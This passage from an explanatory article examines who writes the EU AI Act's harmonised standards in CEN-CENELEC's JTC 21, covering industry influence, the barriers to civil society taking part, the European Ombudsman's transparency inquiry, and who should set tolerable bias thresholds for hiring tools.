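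The estimate of a year is still plausible, since a provider may have to change how it collects data, rebuild its logs and retest its system. EN 18286 allows that long, with more than thirteen months between its citation and 2 December 2027. Any other standard had to be published by the start of December 2026 to give sellers of hiring or credit software a full year, and none had been by late October. Providers can save time by working from the enquiry drafts and preparing for several standards at once, though a start-up with one person in charge of compliance may have to choose which requirement to tackle first. Manufacturers of medical devices and other regulated products have more time, because a standard published as late as August 2027 would still give them a year.

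## Who writes the standards, and whether they should decide questions of rights

In the profile's abstract, Leone de Castris describes the role of the standards but takes no position on whether the right people write them or whether private organisations should do this work at all. Campaigners, consumer groups and academics argue that large companies dominate JTC 21, that it works largely in secret, and that some of the questions before it are political.

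### Who sits on JTC 21

CEN and CENELEC do not publish the committee's membership, so Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, compiled its own list for *Bias baked in* (2025). Its researchers found 143 people by searching LinkedIn for those who mentioned JTC 21, then adding others whose involvement was mentioned in posts or speaker profiles.

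| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

More than half of the corporate employees worked for European companies, and nearly a quarter for American ones. Most European companies had one person on the list, while Microsoft and IBM had four each.

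The list is missing over a quarter of the experts, since the Commission has counted more than 200. Corporate Europe Observatory seems too confident in seeing no reason to suspect that some kinds of member advertise their role more than others. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act can win clients by mentioning a seat on the committee, whereas a civil servant gains little from it.

The Commission has given two different accounts of who sits on the committee. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), officials acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants, and called this natural for highly technical work. In February 2026, the Commission instead cited a questionnaire that the committee's inclusiveness group had sent out in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more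 than half of the experts.

These claims may conflict less than they seem to. Corporate employees made up only 38% of the campaigners' list, which has a corporate majority only if consultants are counted with them. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, the same committee could produce both results. Outsiders can't check this, because CEN and CENELEC keep the questionnaire's results on an internal platform.

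The national committees, some of which do publish their members, offer better evidence of imbalance. By Corporate Europe Observatory's count, industry holds more than half the places on the French, British and Dutch AI committees. Civil society holds 4% of the places on the French committee and two of the 89 on the British one. The committees' makeup matters because only national delegations vote in JTC 21.

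A multinational can also join the national body of every country where it has a branch. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, described experts from different countries defending each other's comments while working for the same company. An anonymous expert recalled people from seven countries who agreed with one another and turned out to have the same line manager. Nobody can verify that story, but Dornier's milder account is on the record and describes the same advantage.

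Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations, according to the same investigation. Delegation heads must present the position their national committee has agreed on, so this does not give Microsoft three votes. But the role probably gives the company some influence over how delegates argue those positions, and early knowledge of where other countries stand.

### Getting a hearing

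Civil society groups and small firms may join too, but taking part is expensive. Most of the experts interviewed for *Inclusive AI governance* (Galvagna, 2023), an Ada Lovelace Institute study, described prohibitive barriers. They cited the time required, the complexity and opacity of the process, and the dominance of industry voices. Galvagna interviewed only a few people, partly because the committee's membership was not public.

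Later interviews by Corporate Europe Observatory support this. An expert from a non-profit organisation waited nine months for access to documents. Natalia Giorgi of the trade union confederation ETUC said that collecting her members' comments while also attending meetings was a full-time job.

EU law tries to offset this by guaranteeing a role in standardisation, and EU funding, to organisations that represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment. According to the European Commission, the yearly grants average €1.65 million for small firms, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for the environment and €366,000 for workers. The total, about €4.2 million a year, covers work on every kind of standard, of which AI is a small part.

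The four categories also fit AI poorly. They suit a law on toys or boilers, but they include no organisation representing people who face discrimination in hiring or migrants assessed by border systems. Galvagna therefore recommended adding categories. Some such groups, including Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, take part anyway, but without the guaranteed role or regular grants.

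In the committee's defence, the Commission's request obliges CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they have helped small firms and societal groups to participate. JTC 21 has had an inclusiveness group, chaired by ETUC, since January 2023. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, holds one of the committee's most important posts, leading the working group on risk management and quality management standards. Anyone can comment on a draft through a national body during the public enquiry.

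The Commission adds that far more civil society experts work on AI than on other product-safety laws. This appears to be true, but those laws mostly concern physical hazards, so they are an undemanding comparison. The civil society experts whom Corporate Europe Observatory interviewed believed they were improving protection for fundamental rights in the working groups. Members there seek consensus and a well-prepared argument can win, but the civil society experts have no vote when the national delegations decide.

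In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), SMEunited, a small-business association, warned that the Commission's October 2026 proposal for new standardisation rules could limit small firms' role to standards that support EU legislation. Small firms would still have a role in the AI Act's harmonised standards. They would lose more influence over other AI standards, which they also use and which large companies already find easier to influence.

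### Confidential drafting and the Ombudsman's inquiry

CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to the bodies taking part in the work. Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes their code of conduct as forbidding members to reveal other participants' identities or employers. But the full sentence, which the European Commission supplied later, applies only to the use of information that is not in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Even so, one member from a non-profit organisation felt unable to say who sat on the committee.

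In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, open minutes and working documents to the public, and secure a better balance of interests. It modelled these demands on the rules for the Commission's own expert groups.

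The European Commission had earlier told the campaigners that it was not responsible for what CEN and CENELEC produce or how they produce it. When the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened her inquiry in September 2025, she found this hard to reconcile with *James Elliott*, in which the Court of Justice required the Commission to monitor the standards organisations in detail. In February 2026 the Commission replied that it accepted that duty and responsibility for the final assessment, but still maintained that the technical content is up to the standards organisations.

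The Commission also rejected the expert-group rules. Members of those groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would shut out every company that sells AI. That is a good reason to reject that requirement, since standards written without AI developers would probably be unworkable. But affiliations could still be made public, and an expert from IBM could stay on the committee if her employer were disclosed. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model. Free access to drafts could well reduce their sales, but publishing a list of employers seems unlikely to.

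The law on access to finished standards is clearer. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), a case brought by two non-profits, the Court held that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the requested harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission accepts that it must disclose such standards, but only after citing them in the Official Journal. Anyone can therefore now request EN 18286, the quality management standard. The ruling gives no right to see the draft standard on bias, which critics can still try to change.

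The Commission correctly concluded that the ruling does not require it to release minutes either, but the question remains open. In the European Ombudsman's April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho pointed out that the Court had taken no position on agendas, minutes or lists of participants. A later applicant could still argue that the standards' effect on fundamental rights creates a public interest in seeing these documents.

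Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards organisations accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to involve civil society more. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the organisations' procedures more transparent, and made a series of suggestions.

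The campaigners lost on their main charge but won some support on secrecy. The decision clears the Commission but does not cover JTC 21, because the Ombudsman has no power over private standards organisations. Her suggestions do not bind the Commission.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted a shortcut that lets them skip the formal vote on a draft. The objection that this overrode the usual search for consensus has some force where rights are at stake. Civil society groups cannot vote, but the formal vote gives them a last chance to see how the working group handled their comments and, if it ignored them, to ask national bodies to vote no.

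One democratic check remains after a standard is cited. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object that the standard fails to meet the law's requirements. The Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation, so Parliament cannot determine the result.

### How far the Commission steers the drafting

The European Commission told the Ombudsman that seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers. Five come from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is implemented. They attend meetings, explain the law and review drafts, but do not vote or write the text. In February 2025 a dozen officials examined all the draft standards then in progress. They found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered.

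An expert active in both JTC 21 and its international counterpart told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had pushed hard for the existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, to serve as the quality management standard. The Commission ruled it unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, departing from it where the Act required. According to the investigation, the dispute delayed the start of work by more than a year.

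The episode counts against the claim that big companies simply get what they want. It also suggests that the Commission may protect the public better than a few extra committee seats for civil society would, because the committee's members know the Commission can refuse to cite a standard.

Whether such steering compromises the standards organisations' independence depends on what the officials insist on. When they hold JTC 21 to the Act's definition of risk, they enforce a choice that legislators made, and a private committee has no good claim to independence from that choice. If they dictated which statistical test to use, they would override the expertise that the Commission sought from the committee. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the law's aims.

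The line is blurry in practice, because a comment that a draft on accuracy needs more detail sounds technical but may decide how strict the standard becomes. The AI Office will also judge texts that its own officials helped to shape, which makes a late rejection less likely and an independent assessment harder. Publishing the officials' comments on each draft would address much of this, because people outside the committee could see which changes the Commission had asked for and hold it responsible for them.

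### Acceptable risk and tolerable bias

Even a balanced and open committee would face questions that expertise alone cannot answer. In her opening letter, the European Ombudsman wrote that CEN and CENELEC would have to make "broader discretionary choices" about what level of safety and protection of rights is appropriate. According to Gornet and Maxwell, the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards as evidence of compliance with fundamental rights.

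Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women meet the employer's criteria. A ranking tool that shortlists exactly those 100 people makes no mistakes by those criteria, but it selects 60% of the men and 40% of the women. To shortlist 50 of each, it would have to drop ten men who meet the criteria and add ten women who do not. The second shortlist may well be fairer if one criterion is an unbroken career, which disadvantages mothers, but it is not fairer if the criterion is a licence to practise medicine. An engineer can measure the differences between men and women in selection rates and error rates, but those measurements do not show which difference matters more or how large a difference is acceptable.

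Under other product laws, the committee often doesn't have to make this kind of decision. Galvagna gives the example of the EU's law on boats, in which legislators set maximum noise levels in decibels, so a standard only has to specify how to measure the noise. The AI Act sets no comparable limit for "acceptable" risk.

JTC 21 could avoid the decision by letting each provider choose its own threshold and standardising only steps such as testing for bias and recording the results. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could complete every such step and still sell a harmful system. Sebastian Hallensleben, then the committee's chair, also said that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce.

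The European Commission's own assessment criteria make this solution difficult. It plans to use a checklist under which a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. A bias standard with a fixed threshold would satisfy the checklist, but private organisations would then have decided how much discrimination the law allows. A standard that let each provider set the threshold would avoid that problem but arguably fail the checklist.

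More civil society members would help with part of this. Someone from an equality body may notice that a test compares men with women but doesn't measure results for older women separately, or that a company has treated a career break as a sign of poor performance. They can also explain how courts have applied discrimination law. But they have no more authority than an engineer from Microsoft to decide how many wrongful rejections society should accept. Galvagna, who favours wider participation, also doubts that it would supply the political and legal guidance the Act lacks.

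However, even an unbalanced committee is probably better than hundreds of companies deciding alone. Without a standard, the decision falls to each provider rather than to Parliament. Each provider has a direct financial interest in a lenient answer and usually assesses its own system. A threshold from JTC 21 would at least be the same for everyone, and the Commission would have reviewed it.

Critics therefore want a public body to make the decision. In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Yeung and Shaw propose that the Commission preside over politically disputed digital standards through common specifications. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) places the remedy earlier, in legislation specific enough to leave standards organisations little discretion. BEUC also wants an official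 check that no legislative proposal delegates lawmaking to them. Galvagna suggested a public benchmarking institute for the questions that JTC 21 avoids.

BEUC's approach is the most democratic, but it comes too late for the AI Act unless legislators reopen Articles 9 and 10. Common specifications are more realistic. The European Commission, unlike CEN and CENELEC, answers to Parliament and the courts. It could set just the disputed thresholds and leave JTC 21 to standardise the methods of measurement. But it would still have to interpret the same vague words, and companies would lobby it too. In February 2026 the Commission had no plans for common specifications, although it might issue guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. For now, JTC 21 can either decide how much bias is tolerable in a hiring tool or leave that decision to the company that sells it.
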